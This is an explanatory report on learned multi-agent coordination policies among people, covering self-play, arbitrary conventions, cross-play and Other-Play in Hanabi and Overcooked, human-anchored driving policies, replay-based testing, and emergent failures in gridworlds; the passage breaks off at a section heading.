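# Learned multi-agent coordination among people: safety problems and the difficulty of certification

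## What is a learned coordination policy, and where does it share space with people?

Multi-agent reinforcement learning (MARL) trains several machines to work together without engineers specifying how. Engineers let the machines try actions in a simulator and score the results, and over millions of attempts the machines' behaviour shifts towards whatever scored well. This produces a *policy*, a rule, now usually a neural network, that maps what a machine observes to what it does next. When each machine's best move depends on what the others do, their policies together form a learned scheme of coordination. Some of these schemes already operate around people, and engineers are preparing others for use on roads, in warehouse aisles and in carrying heavy loads with people.

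### Two robots and a walker

For example, a hospital corridor might be wide enough for two robots or people to pass, but not three. Robot A is carrying a parcel east, robot B is carrying one west, and a woman is walking east a few metres behind A.

Each robot is an *agent*, the field's word for anything that chooses actions and receives a score for them. At each short time step, a robot gets an *observation* from its sensors, which covers its own position and speed, the walls and the objects nearby. Robot A's observation does not include B's destination, or anyone standing round the corner. The robot then takes an *action*, such as driving on, slowing down, steering left, steering right or stopping. After each step the simulator issues a *reward*, a number the training algorithm uses to judge how things went. In the corridor a robot gets +1 for arriving, −1 for touching anything and 0 otherwise.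 Rewards this simple are also used in research. In *Human-like autonomy emerges from self-play and a pinch of human data*, Cornelisse, Hunt and colleagues (2026) trained simulated cars on the same three numbers, with −1 for leaving the road as well.

The *joint policy* is the policies of all the agents taken together. Whether two robots get past each other depends on the joint policy, so inspecting only one of them isn't enough to tell. The rule "steer to your own left when something approaches" works well if both robots follow it, but causes a head-on collision if the other robot steers to its own right.

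### The Markov game

The standard mathematical model for this is the *Markov game*, also known as a stochastic game. It has these parts:

- **Agents**, numbered $i = 1, \dots, n$. In the corridor $n = 2$.
- **States.** $s_t$ is the complete description of the world at step $t$: where both robots and the walker are, how fast they are moving, who is carrying what.
- **Local observations.** $o_t^i$ is the part of $s_t$ that reaches agent $i$.
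- **Actions.** $a_t^i$ is what agent $i$ does at step $t$, and the *joint action* $a_t = (a_t^1, \dots, a_t^n)$ lists what all of them do at once.
- **Transitions.** $P(s_{t+1} \mid s_t, a_t)$ is the probability of each possible next state, given the present state and the joint action. "Markov" refers to the fact that nothing earlier matters.
- **Rewards.** $r_t^i$ is agent $i$'s reward at step $t$.

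Some writers use "stochastic game" only when the agents see the whole state. Otherwise they call it a *partially observable* stochastic game, as *Learning to Drive in New Cities Without Human Demonstrations* (Wang, Rahmani and colleagues, 2026) does. This report uses "stochastic game" for both.

Agent $i$'s policy $\pi^i(a^i \mid o^i)$ gives the probability of each action for each observation, and $\pi = (\pi^1, \dots, \pi^n)$ is the joint policy. Training tries to raise each agent's *discounted return*:

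$$J^i(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_{\pi}\left[\sum_{t=0}^{T} \gamma^t \, r_t^i\right]$$

Here $T$ is the last step, and $\mathbb{E}_{\pi}$ is the average over the ways a run could unfold when every agent follows $\pi$. The *discount factor* $\gamma$, a number between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less. Agent $i$'s return depends on all of $\pi$, so a change in B's network can change A's return even if A's network stays the same.

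Under this formula with $\gamma = 0.99$, a robot that arrives at step 20 earns $0.99^{20} \approx 0.82$. If it first waits ten steps for the walker, it earns $0.99^{30} \approx 0.74$. If it squeezes past her and touches her at step 10, the run ends with a return of about −0.90. Squeezing past therefore has the higher expected return as long as contact happens in fewer than about 4.5% of passes. No hospital would accept that rate, and nobody chose it; it follows from the +1, the −1 and the 0.99. Raising the penalty to 100 lowers the break-even point to roughly one pass in 1,200, but the formula still trades some risk of contact for a faster arrival.

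In this formula, a pedestrian is part of $P$, which describes how the world moves from one state to the next. She isn't one of the $n$ agents because nobody is training her, so whoever builds the simulator has to model her behaviour. Sisask, Tampuu and Matiisen (2026), in *What Emerges and What Breaks in Self-Play Driving*, trained cars on a detailed map of Tartu, Estonia, with pedestrians who cross the road along paths computed in advance and so never step back for a car. Training therefore maximises the return among simulated pedestrians, and real ones may behave differently.

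### How the training works

Training starts with a network that acts roughly at random. The algorithm runs the simulation and compares the result of each action with the prediction of a second network, the *critic*. It then makes actions that turned out better than predicted more probable and the others less probable. The usual algorithm in driving work, proximal policy optimisation (PPO), limits how much each update can change these probabilities. The cycle of simulation and update repeats many times. Cornelisse and colleagues ran 20 billion simulated steps, about 63 years of driving, in 15 hours on a single consumer graphics card.

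Robot A needs a partner to practise with, and a hand-written one would be either too weak or too much work to write. In *self-play*, the partner is a copy of A. Both start out unskilled and improve together, so practice gets harder as A gets better, and nobody has to design lessons.

Self-play usually goes together with *shared parameters*, where one set of network weights drives every agent. Wang and colleagues share parameters because the network then does not grow with the number of vehicles, and data from every vehicle help to train it. Sharing also lets designers add agents later. In *Real-World Deployment and Assessment of a Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning-Based Variable Speed Limit*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) trained eight controllers for electronic speed-limit signs on a simulated seven-mile stretch of highway, then used the same network for 67 signs on a real highway.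 The agents still act differently because each feeds its own observation into the shared network.

In the corridor, "both steer right" and "both steer left" earn the same return. Chance events early in training decide which of the two the copies learn, and from then on neither gains by switching alone. The result is a *convention*, one of several equally good ways to coordinate, which works only if everyone involved follows it. The walker also has conventions, which she learned from a lifetime of walking through corridors.

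Designers often use the simulator's full state during training. In *centralised training with decentralised execution*, the critic receives this full state, while each policy receives only its own agent's observation. After training, the critic is no longer used and the agents act on local information. *Physical Contracts for Plug-Compatible Human-Humanoid Collaboration* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) trained two simulated carriers in this way, then put a humanoid robot at one end of the load and a person at the other. In the robot's observation, measurements of the person's movements replaced the data on the simulated partner.

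In the corridor, the critic's input included the man behind the corner, but the robot's does not. If the robot slows down at blind corners, it does so because slowing raised its average reward in training. How much it slows depends on how often the simulator put somebody behind such corners.

### Why learn coordination at all?

The usual reason given for learning a coordination policy instead of writing it by hand is that the number of joint positions and actions grows exponentially with the number of agents. If each agent can be in any of 100 positions, two agents have $100 \times 100 = 10{,}000$ joint positions, and five have $100^5$, or 10 billion. An engineer writing one instruction per second would need more than 300 years to cover them all. Joint actions multiply in the same way. Each of the 34 signs on the westbound side of that highway can show one of five speed limits, which allows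 about $6 \times 10^{23}$ combinations, and the system picks one every 30 seconds.

I̶t̶ ̶w̶o̶u̶l̶d̶

 be wrong to conclude that the count makes learning necessary. "Keep right" is one short rule and it covers all 10 billion cases. Hand-written coordination works when somebody can think of the rule, and it gets harder as the group gets denser. Finding the best collision-free routes for a group is NP-hard, as Li, Zhao and Zhang (2026) point out in *CARVS*, which means that nobody knows a method that stays fast in every case as the group grows. That is where a learned shortcut can earn its keep. MIT News' *AI system learns to keep warehouse robot traffic running smoothly* covers one: a network that decides which robots go first delivered about 25% more packages per robot than conventional methods, in simulated warehouses.

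Learning also shifts manual work to other tasks more than it eliminates it. According to Cornelisse and colleagues, Gigaflow, the best-known self-play driving system, needed nine individually tuned reward terms before its cars drove naturally. The engineer no longer has to write a rule for the 10 billion joint positions, but someone still has to find out what the network does in them.

### Where such policies stand today

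The speed-limit signs are the clearest case of a learned joint policy operating among the public. They have run since 8 March 2024 on 17 miles of Interstate 24 near Nashville, Tennessee. Self-play driving remains mostly in simulation. Cusumano-Towner and colleagues trained Gigaflow's policy on 1.6 billion simulated kilometres (*Robust Autonomy Emerges from Self-Play*, 2025). Sisask and colleagues aim to put their policy on a real car in Tartu but have not yet done so. The truck-software company PlusAI uses self-play to generate difficult traffic from which its driving system learns (*Self-Play Reinforcement Learning*, 2026). The humanoid has carried loads with people in physical tests.

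| Setting | Learned | Written by hand |
|---|---|---|
| Highway signs (Zhang and colleagues, 2025) | Which of five speed limits each sign should show | Corrections that keep the limits within highway rules |
| Self-play cars (Sisask and colleagues) | Steering and acceleration | Reward terms and the method for choosing routes |
| Trucks (PlusAI) | The simulated traffic and the driving policy | Collision checks on each planned path |
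| Humanoid carrier (Zhang and colleagues, 2026) | A limited adjustment, 11 numbers, to the robot's planned movement; a pretrained model also proposes paths | The check on those paths, the whole-body controller and the stopping rules |
| Warehouse robots (MIT News) | Which robot goes first | The planner that moves each robot |

Warehouses are a less clear case, because robots, staff and learning are all present there but not always in the same system. Amazon has deployed more than a million robots. In *DeepFleet* (2025), Amazon Robotics trained networks on the recorded movements of hundreds of thousands of them to forecast how a fleet will move. A central coordinator issues the tasks. Amazon says that DeepFleet will coordinate its robots and improve their travel time by 10%, but the paper measures the accuracy of the forecasts and treats routing as a later application, so Amazon's claim goes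 beyond the published evidence.

Li and colleagues study warehouses where staff walk the aisles and load the robots by hand. They tested an entirely hand-written planner in simulation. They judge that learned methods often have trouble meeting the response times needed for working with people. Their model also shows how little information a planner can have about people. Most warehouses do not track where workers are, so the planner receives only whether a given robot is currently busy with a person, and the model counts collisions between robots but not between robots and workers.

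In the systems closest to the public, including the signs and the trucks, a hand-written part can overrule the learned one. Waymo's *Demonstrably Safe AI for Autonomous Driving* (2025) describes the same arrangement in robotaxis, where a separate onboard layer verifies the paths that the learned driver produces. The designers evidently do not rely on the learned part alone, for two reasons. Machines that learned to coordinate with one another may fail around people who were never part of the training, and it is hard to rule out such failures before people encounter the machines.

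## Why can agents that coordinate well with each other fail with people?

Two robots can coordinate perfectly with each other and still run into people, because many coordination problems have several equally good solutions and self-play settles on one of them by chance. The hospital corridor is about the smallest example, since keeping left and keeping right work equally well there as long as both robots do the same. Scoring a pass as 1 and a collision as 0, so that the average score is the share of successful passes, gives this table:

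| | B keeps left | B keeps right |
|---|---|---|
| **A keeps left** | 1 | 0 |
| **A keeps right** | 0 | 1 |

Suppose engineers train the robots twice and change only the random numbers that start the training. The first run settles on "right" and the second on "left", and both get the highest possible self-play score, 1. In a hospital where 95% of people keep right, robots from the first run get past people 95% of the time, and robots from the second run 5% of the time. The engineers can't predict this difference from the self-play scores.

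In general, if a robot keeps right with probability $q$ and people keep right with probability $p$, the two scores are

$$\text{with a copy of itself: } q^2 + (1-q)^2 \qquad\qquad \text{with people: } pq + (1-p)(1-q).$$

The first expression doesn't contain $p$, so training that maximises it can't depend on what people do.

Even the run that happened to learn the side most people choose fails with one person in twenty, and no robot that always picks the same side can do better. To improve on that, a robot has to notice which way each person is drifting and adapt to it.

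Agents trained by self-play have beaten the best human players at Go and poker, but they do badly at cooperating with people. *On the Utility of Learning about Humans for Human-AI Coordination* (Carroll, Shah and colleagues, 2019) explains the difference with two tiny games. In the competitive game, the agent plans for the worst and expects 3 points, but gets 7 when the human makes a mistake. In the cooperative game, the agent expects 8 points because it counts on its partner to choose the best option, but both get 1 when the human chooses something else. Unexpected human moves therefore help an agent that planned for the worst, but can hurt one that relied on its partner to choose the best option.

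### The kitchen experiment

Carroll and colleagues tested this in a simplified version of the video game *Overcooked*. Two chefs share a small kitchen. They put three onions in a pot, wait 20 time steps, tip the soup into a dish and deliver it, which earns both players 20 points. The researchers designed five kitchens, most of them to make it hard for the chefs either to move around each other or to divide up the work.

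The researchers first recorded about 16 games played by pairs of people in each kitchen and split the recordings into two halves. On each half they trained a network by *behaviour cloning*, which teaches it to predict what the recorded person did next. One clone served as a training partner and the other as the human proxy in the tests, so the agents weren't tested with the clone they had practised with.

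Agents trained by self-play scored very well with copies of themselves. When paired with the human proxy, they struggled to match even the clone, which only imitates people. Training a population of agents together didn't fix this. An agent trained with the clone did much better than both the self-play and population-trained agents.

The researchers then recruited 60 people online, each of whom played with one type of agent in all five kitchens. The agent that had practised with the clone scored significantly higher than the self-play agents (p = 0.01) and the population-trained ones (p < 0.01). It was ahead in three kitchens and about level with the best alternative in the other two. Its advantage was smaller than in simulation. The researchers guess that people worked out the agents' habits and adapted to them, which the clone could not do.

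One failure, in a kitchen called Coordination Ring, was a version of the corridor problem. The walkway there runs in a loop, and for any given part of the job the self-play agents usually went round in one direction. People had no such preference, so the agents kept bumping into them until the person gave way. In another kitchen, the self-play agents used only the top of two pots. When a person filled the bottom one, the agent stood waiting for soup from the top.

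The human models also had problems. They sometimes got stuck, for example by repeatedly walking into each other, until the researchers added a rule that made a stuck clone move at random. In two kitchens the clones played poorly. A planning program that relied on one clone but was paired with the other got caught in loops and did much worse, so relying on a wrong model of people can make coordination worse.

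Practising with a clone may instead help because the clone behaves more erratically than a self-play partner and so exposes the agent to more situations, whether or not it resembles a person. Carroll and colleagues thought this unlikely but didn't rule it out. Later work on varied partners makes it look more plausible.

### Measuring arbitrary conventions with cross-play

Experiments with people are slow and expensive, so researchers wanted a cheaper warning sign. The usual one is *cross-play*, which pairs agents from separate training runs. For two joint policies $\pi_1$ and $\pi_2$ in a two-player game, the cross-play score is

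$$\mathrm{XP}(\pi_1, \pi_2) = \tfrac{1}{2}\Big( J(\pi_1^1, \pi_2^2) + J(\pi_2^1, \pi_1^2) \Big),$$

where $J$ is the expected return and the superscript gives the seat in the game. Each run supplies one player, and then they swap seats. Researchers average this score over all pairs of different runs and compare it with the average self-play score. If ten corridor runs split evenly between left and right, each run matches four of the nine others. Self-play is then 1 and cross-play about 0.44.

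The best-known results come from Hanabi, a cooperative card game in which players see everyone's cards except their own. Players try to build five coloured stacks in order, for a maximum of 25 points, and three mistakes end the game. They have a limited supply of hints for telling each other the colour or rank of their cards, so a pair that plays together a lot can do better by giving the hints extra meanings.

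Hu, Lerer and colleagues (2020), in *"Other-Play" for Zero-Shot Coordination*, trained 12 agents with each of four methods, varying the random seed and the shape of the network. They started from the Simplified Action Decoder (SAD), then among the strongest learning methods for the game.

| Method | Self-play | Cross-play |
|---|---|---|
| SAD | 23.97 | 2.52 |
| SAD + Other-Play | 23.93 | 15.32 |
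| SAD + extra prediction task | 24.09 | 17.65 |
| SAD + extra prediction task + Other-Play | 24.06 | 22.07 |

The self-play scores are nearly the same in all four rows, while the cross-play scores range from 2.5 to 22. Agents that scored 24 out of 25 with their training partners scored close to nothing with other agents that had learned by the same method. In one mismatched pair, an agent hinted the fifth colour to mean "discard your first card", but its partner treated the hint as an instruction to play the second card. This is an example of *opaque coordination*, where agents rely on learned regularities that nobody wrote down and that are hard to read from their networks.

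High cross-play is only weak evidence that agents will work well with people, though low cross-play is a good reason to expect trouble. Suppose a quirk of the corridor simulator, such as a slightly off-centre starting position, leads all ten runs to settle on "left". Cross-play is then a perfect 1, but the robots still fail with 95% of people. Something similar happened in Hanabi, where Hu and colleagues also tested a strong self-play agent from earlier work. It scored 20.99 with agents that differed from it only in their random seed, but averaged 9.15 with people.

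### Removing arbitrary choices

The *Other-Play* rows in the table refer to Hu and colleagues' own remedy, which they explain with a game. You and a stranger each choose one of ten levers without talking, and you both get a point if you choose the same one. If the levers are identical, you can only guess, and you earn 0.1 on average. If one lever pays 0.9 instead of 1, choosing at random among the other nine earns 1/9 on average, or about 0.11. The sensible choice is the 0.9 lever, because it is the only one that both of you can single out. Agents trained by self-play never choose it, because a pair that trains together can agree on a lever that pays 1.

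Other-Play starts from a list $\Phi$ of the problem's *symmetries*, which are ways of relabelling the situation that change nothing important. In Hanabi these are the ways of renaming the five colours. Training then looks for

$$\pi^* = \arg\max_{\pi} \; \mathbb{E}_{\phi \sim \Phi}\left[ J\big(\pi^1, \phi(\pi^2)\big) \right],$$

the policy that scores best on average when a random relabelling $\phi$ scrambles the partner's version of it. In practice, the training program shuffles the colour names separately for each agent before every game, so that one agent's blue might be the other's red. "Blue means play your fifth card" then earns nothing, because the partner receives the hint under some other colour. Only conventions that survive the shuffling pay off. Some odd ones do survive, such as using a hint of *any* colour to mean "play your fifth card", which one of the Other-Play agents learned.

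Hu and colleagues tested the Other-Play agent with 20 members of a board game club, who knew Hanabi but weren't experts. Each played one game with it and one with the earlier self-play agent, without being told anything about either. They averaged 15.75 points with the Other-Play agent and lost all three lives in 45% of games. With the self-play agent, they averaged 9.15 points and lost all three lives in 85% of games. In pairs of games played with the same deck, the Other-Play agent scored higher in 15 of 20, tied in 2 and scored lower in 3. This is a real improvement, though the study was small and 15.75 is well short of the 22 points that such agents scored with each other. It is also close to the average of about 15 that a hand-written program designed for playing with people had reached in an earlier experiment.

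Other-Play does not help in the basic corridor. Left and right are symmetric, so training mirrors the partner half the time, and every policy scores exactly 0.5 whichever side it prefers. Other-Play would help if the robots had an option that didn't depend on sides, such as waiting outside until whoever entered first has come through. Waiting is slower, just as the 0.9 lever scores less, but the partner doesn't need to know any convention about sides. Other-Play still wouldn't teach the robots that people keep right, because it is designed to ignore labels such as "right". Its mathematical guarantee also applies only when the partner follows Other-Play.

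Other-Play also needs someone to supply the list of symmetries. Cui, Hu and colleagues (2022), in *K-level Reasoning for Zero-Shot Coordination in Hanabi*, note that finding these symmetries is computationally hard, and propose a method that doesn't need them. It trains a series of policies, each as the best response to the one before it. Hu and colleagues had tried a version of this and got cross-play scores below 3. Cui and colleagues trained all the policies at the same time and got results competitive with Other-Play, including when paired with a bot that imitates human players.

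Agents from different versions of a training program can coordinate about as well as agents from separate runs of one version. Wolski, Hoernle and colleagues (2026), in *Is Inter-Seed Cross-Play Enough?*, built 22 versions of the Other-Play training method that differed in details such as network type and learning-rate schedule, and kept the 11 that played competently. Agents scored 4.89 with partners from the same version and 4.85 with partners from other versions, which is no meaningful difference. The study covered one game and one training method, and all the partners were machines, so it remains unclear whether cross-play between runs of one program predicts how well agents will coordinate with other companies' programs or with people.

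### Training with varied partners

Strouse, McKee and colleagues (2021), in *Collaborating with Humans without Human Data*, use the corridor itself as their example. Two agents can pass on either side, and a good partner switches sides when a person clearly prefers one. Their method, *Fictitious Co-Play*, has two stages:

1. They train 32 agents by self-play, each from a different random start, so that the agents end up with different conventions. They save each agent at the beginning of training, halfway to its final score, and at the end. This gives a pool of 96 partners, from hopeless to skilled.
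2. They train one new agent to do as well as possible with partners drawn from the pool. The partners no longer learn, so the new agent has to adapt to them.

Strouse and colleagues tested this in their own version of the cooking game. The agent and a human proxy cloned from recorded games delivered 10.6 soups per episode, but 4.7 when the agent's training pool contained only fully trained partners. With a partner that acted at random, the same change cut deliveries from 8.6 to 1.0. Practice with bad partners evidently matters a lot, perhaps because people new to a task make mistakes that a fully trained agent never makes.

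The researchers then recruited 114 people online. Every participant played with agents from each training method and reported after every second game which of the last two partners they preferred. Fictitious Co-Play scored significantly higher than self-play, population training, and Carroll and colleagues' method of practising with a cloned human, and participants also preferred it. This supports the idea that a clone helps partly by adding variety. But the clone was trained on very little data, half of five recorded games per kitchen. The study therefore shows that a varied pool of partners can beat a small amount of human data, but not how it would compare with a large amount.

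An agent trained with a pool of self-play partners can also fail with people who have different preferences, because every partner in the pool was trying to maximise the same reward. *Learning Zero-Shot Cooperation with Humans, Assuming Humans Are Biased* (2023) gives an example from a kitchen that stocks onions and tomatoes, where onion soup earns the highest reward. Some people may dislike onions and pick up only tomatoes. No partner in the pool did this, so the Fictitious Co-Play agent ignores what the person is doing and adds onions to the tomatoes, which makes a soup that earns no reward. The paper proposes adding partners with other preferences, including partners that score badly.

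*Diverse Conventions for Human-AI Collaboration* (2023) deliberately trains partners to have different conventions instead of relying on random starts. In a test with 25 people in Coordination Ring, a small kitchen, its agent was the only one of four to do better than an expert human partner, whose teams averaged 3.25 (p = 0.045). The researchers also looked at 5,000 situations from these games. In nearly half of them (2,349), one particular convention was more than 50% likely to explain what was happening.

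A pool of training partners covers only the habits that someone included deliberately or that arose by chance. That may be enough for a kitchen, where there are few habits to cover, but a city street has many more.

### Tuning the reward and randomising the simulator

Driving has far more arbitrary choices than a corridor. Cornelisse and colleagues point out that a car rewarded only for reaching its destination safely may learn to get there in reverse, sideways or on the wrong side of the road. The direct remedy is to add terms to the reward until the driving looks normal. In the corridor, this could be a penalty of 0.01 for each step on the left-hand side, which breaks the tie so that every training run learns to keep right. This method works for conventions that a designer has noticed and can write down as a number.

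Gigaflow, the 2025 system with nine tuned reward terms mentioned in the first section, combines this with randomisation. According to *SHRED* (2026), one network controls all the vehicles, pedestrians and cyclists, and extra input variables make it act differently from one road user to the next. The same network can drive one car hurriedly and another cautiously, and each has to cope with the other. Sisask and colleagues, who use a similar method for their cars in Tartu, confirm that varying the reward in this way produces the intended range of driving styles.

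The variety in Gigaflow's training is limited. According to *SHRED*, the simulated pedestrians obey the same equations of motion as the cars, so they can't sidestep or turn on the spot. *TerraZero* (2026) notes that the training used only synthetic maps.

Gigaflow did well on nuPlan, a driving benchmark built from recorded traffic. *DriveZero* (2026), a technical report from the carmaker Xiaomi, lists Gigaflow's score on one standard set of scenes as 93.80 out of 100, compared with 80.32 for replaying what the human driver did. This doesn't show that Gigaflow drives better than a person, because the other vehicles in this version of the test don't repeat what they did in the recording. A formula called the Intelligent Driver Model controls them, mainly by keeping a safe gap to the car in front, so the human driver's recorded path no longer fits the traffic around it. The score measures how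 well Gigaflow drives among vehicles controlled by that formula.

### Anchoring self-play to human data

Instead of describing human conventions in a reward, engineers can take them from recordings. Cornelisse and colleagues do this in two steps. They first clone a policy $\tau$, the *anchor*, from a small sample of human driving. They then freeze the anchor and train a new policy $\pi_\theta$ by self-play, while minimising

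$$\mathcal{L}(\theta) = \mathcal{L}_{\text{PPO}}(\theta) + \lambda \, \mathbb{E}_{o \sim \rho_{\pi_\theta}}\Big[ D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\tau(\cdot \mid o) \,\|\, \pi_\theta(\cdot \mid o)\big) \Big].$$

The first term is the usual self-play loss. The second is a penalty for driving unlike the anchor. $\lambda$ sets how much it counts, and the average runs over the situations $o$ that the new policy actually gets into. $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$ is the *Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence*, a standard measure of how far apart two probability distributions are:

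$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\tau \,\|\, \pi) = \sum_a \tau(a \mid o) \log \frac{\tau(a \mid o)}{\pi(a \mid o)}.$$

Suppose the anchor keeps right 95% of the time in the corridor, as people do. A policy that keeps left 95% of the time gets a penalty of 2.65, and one that keeps right 99% of the time gets a penalty of 0.04. Both get almost the same reward in self-play, so even a small $\lambda$ is enough to make the keep-right policy score higher.

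Copying people isn't enough. A robot that copied the anchor exactly would choose its side at random, keeping right 95% of the time. It would get past people in only $0.95^2 + 0.05^2 \approx 90.5\%$ of encounters, compared with 95% for a robot that always keeps right. The reward pushes the policy towards what works with its partners, and the anchor determines which of several working solutions it learns.

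The results come from 10,000 nine-second traffic scenes that the policies had not trained on. In each scene, a policy drives one car, and everyone else moves exactly as recorded. An *at-fault* collision is one that the policy's car causes. The score is the share of runs in which the car reaches its destination without touching anything or leaving the road.

| Training | Human driving data | At-fault collisions | Left the road | Score |
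|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain self-play | none | 2.1% | 0.6% | 0.967 |
| Anchored self-play | 10 minutes | 1.4% | 1.4% | 0.941 |
| Anchored self-play | 30 minutes | 0.7% | 1.4% | 0.968 |
| Anchored self-play | 3 hours | 0.6% | 1.2% | 0.973 |
| Anchored self-play | 30 hours | 0.8% | 1.1% | 0.976 |
| Imitation (SMART) | 52 days | 1.6% | 1.1% | 0.654 |

Half an hour of human driving data cut at-fault collisions by about two thirds, and more data made little difference after that. This is probably because self-play already teaches the car to drive, so the human data only have to shift it toward some of the ways of driving that work equally well in self-play.

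The anchor also made collisions milder. The share involving a change in speed of more than 15 mph, above which serious injury becomes much more likely, was 23.3% with plain self-play and 2.0% with the anchor. The anchored cars took 64 steps on average to finish a scene instead of 38, kept longer gaps and yielded more at junctions. Cars trained with plain self-play rush because the discount factor makes an early arrival worth more, and people don't drive that way.

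The overall score barely changed, though, from 0.967 without the anchor to 0.968 with 30 minutes of data, because the anchored cars left the road about twice as often. On the 200 hardest scenes, the anchored policies caused collisions in 2.1–2.8% of runs. Some of these collisions were unavoidable, because a recorded car cut in with almost no room to react.

*SPACeR* (Chang, Rangesh and colleagues, 2025) uses a much stronger anchor, a large reference model trained on recorded traffic that predicts how every road user in a scene will move. The reference model takes the whole scene as input, while the policy in training observes only its surroundings. Each action earns a bonus of $\log \pi_{\text{ref}}(a \mid s)$, which is higher the more likely the action is under the reference model $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, and training also includes a KL penalty.

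Chang and colleagues' penalty runs in the opposite direction, $D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi_\theta \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}})$, so it treats rare habits differently. If a robot always keeps right in the corridor, Cornelisse and colleagues' penalty is infinite, because the robot never does something that 5% of people do. Chang and colleagues' penalty is only 0.05. It mostly penalizes a policy for doing things that people don't do, and lets it ignore a minority habit.

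Chang and colleagues measure realism, or how closely simulated traffic resembles recorded traffic, on a benchmark from Waymo. Plain self-play scored 0.710, SPACeR 0.741 and the best pure imitation model 0.766. SPACeR's policy has only about 65,000 parameters and runs about ten times as fast as the imitation models, which suits its main purpose of providing lifelike traffic for testing other driving systems. In the main experiments, pedestrians and cyclists followed their recorded paths during training. Cornelisse and colleagues object that this makes it hard to tell how much of the gain comes from the anchor and how much from the recorded people in the simulation.

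A policy trained on human data also learns the conventions of the place where the data were collected. Wang and colleagues took a policy cloned from driving in Singapore, where traffic keeps left, and ran it in a simulation of Boston. In one scene with four controlled cars, a car drifted into the oncoming lane and hit another head-on after 3.6 seconds. Three of the four cars collided, and none reached its destination. After further training by anchored self-play on a map of Boston, all four kept right and arrived, and the failure rate across Boston scenes fell from 63.3% to 13.6%. A map shows which side to drive on, but Wang and colleagues acknowledge that it doesn't capture local driving culture, such as how pushy a driver is expected to be at a merge.

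### Replayed people do not react

The 0.6% and 2.1% figures come from tests against recorded drivers, who were reacting to whatever car was there on the day and can't respond to the policy's car. If the policy's car brakes early, the recorded driver behind it keeps going and may hit it, which is why the researchers count at-fault collisions separately. If the policy's car moves into a gap, the recorded driver neither brakes nor speeds up to close it. A real driver might do either, so the tests can make the policy look safer or less safe than it is.

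Good replay results can be misleading. Cornelisse and colleagues trained some policies directly against the recordings instead of by self-play, so these policies learned to drive among cars that never respond. They had the best replay results, causing collisions in 0.2–0.3% of runs. When every car in the scene ran the same policy and could react, the rate rose to 0.8–1.2%.

Replay scores are therefore useful for comparing training methods. They are evidence that a policy's habits fit the recorded traffic, but they don't test live interaction with people. Cornelisse and colleagues call it an open question how far their results carry over to the road.

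### Tests with live people

The humanoid robot that carries loads is the best counterexample to the idea that self-trained partners fail with people. Zhang and colleagues trained it in simulation with a second learning carrier and no human data, and froze its policy before a person took the other end of the load. Motion-capture cameras tracked the person. For comparison, the researchers trained another policy with a scripted partner, which followed fixed rules with some random noise. Each policy got five physical trials per task:

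| Task | Trained with a learning partner | Trained with a scripted partner |
|---|---|---|
| Pushing an object into the right orientation | 100% | 100% |
| Carrying through tight spaces | 100% | 40% |
| Carrying a very long object | 80% | 40% |

Training with learning partners also gave better results in simulation, with average success of 77–82%, compared with 56.5% for scripted partners. Practicing with a partner that adapts seems to have prepared the robot for people, who also adapt.

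The robot's design probably helped as much as its training. A separate planner picks one route for the load and a geometric check approves it, so the robot and person don't have to settle on left or right by convention. The learned policy makes only limited adjustments to the planned movement. The robot and person also hold the same object, so each can immediately feel when the other does something different. Two strangers in a corridor have none of these aids. The number of trials is also small. A robot that fails three times in ten would still get through five trials without a failure about 17% of the time.

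Human-participant studies from 2025 still use *Overcooked*. *CooT* (2025), a paper on agents that adapt to a partner during play, had each participant play with seven agents in each of three layouts. This is a more demanding comparison than Carroll and colleagues' design, where each person played with only one type of agent, but players still lose only a few points for a collision.

Xiaomi has put a policy trained partly by self-play on a small fleet of its own vehicles. *DriveZero* describes a drive along a crowded city street. The training used recorded traffic to set up scenes and destinations, but the policy did not learn by copying human driving. It trained with a mixed pool of partners, in which some simulated cars ran the policy itself and others followed a formula or a recording. Self-play added little on the nuPlan benchmark, which the developers attribute to the benchmark's other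 cars not interacting naturally. They still use self-play for real roads because it exposes the policy to more natural interactions. The evidence from the road is a demonstration video, with no collision rate.

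## What unexpected behaviour appears when agents learn together?

Learned policies can also fail among themselves, even when each machine passes every check on its own. Altmann, Schönberger and colleagues (2024), in *Emergence in Multi-Agent Systems*, give a formal definition of such *emergent behaviour*. They start from a specification $\mathcal{F}$, a test that comes out true if a system behaves as required and false if it doesn't. Behaviour is emergent when

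$$\mathcal{F}(\pi) \neq \mathcal{F}(\pi^1) \wedge \dots \wedge \mathcal{F}(\pi^n).$$

The left side is the result for the joint policy. The symbol $\wedge$ means "and", so the right side is true only if every agent passes on its own.

A robot that keeps left and one that keeps right each pass the test "reach the end of the hospital corridor without touching anything" when alone, but fail it when they meet. The right side of the definition is then true and the left side false. The definition also covers beneficial surprises, such as two robots carrying a load that neither could lift alone.

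Whether a behaviour counts as emergent depends on the specification. For example, a group of cars can meet a specification that only forbids collisions but fail one that also requires them to respect the right of way.

### Two agents and a doorway

Altmann and colleagues built two small *gridworlds*, maps of square cells on which an agent moves one cell up, down, left or right at each step. An agent loses 1 point per step and gains 50 for reaching a target, so short routes score best. It observes its own position and that of its nearest target, but not the other agent. The researchers trained the agents separately by reinforcement learning and then put two of them on one map, as a factory might do with robots from different vendors. Agents that planned their routes with a hand-written algorithm failed in the same ways as the trained ones.

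In one gridworld, two rooms share a doorway that only one agent can use at a time. Each agent starts in one room and has its target in the other. Both start equally far from the door and take their shortest routes, so they arrive together and block each other. Neither backs off, because nothing in its observation or reward concerns the other agent. The run ends after 30 steps with neither agent at its target. Each agent would have reached its target alone, so this is emergent behaviour under the formula.

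To fix this for the learning agents, the researchers gave one of them an extra target to visit first whenever both were equally far from their targets. This delayed that agent by two steps, and both agents then finished within 13 steps on average. For the planning agents, the researchers changed the penalty for crossing each cell, so that the route with the lowest total penalty led one agent around the middle of its room while the other came through. These agents needed 16.8 steps on average. The penalty formula uses the coordinates of this map, so another building would need another formula. Letting each agent observe the other would be more direct, but Altmann and colleagues point out that this information isn't always available in practice.

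The other gridworld produces wasted effort instead of a standstill. Coins lie along a quarter circle, and one agent starts equally far from the coins at the two ends. If it heads for the end nearer to its partner, the partner reaches each coin first, and the agent follows behind without collecting any. The remedy for the learning agents increases a coin's estimated distance if the other agent is on the way to it, which sends the agents to different ends. The chase appeared in 15 of 20 random arrangements of coins, and the remedies saved at least four steps on average.

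### A goal approximated twice

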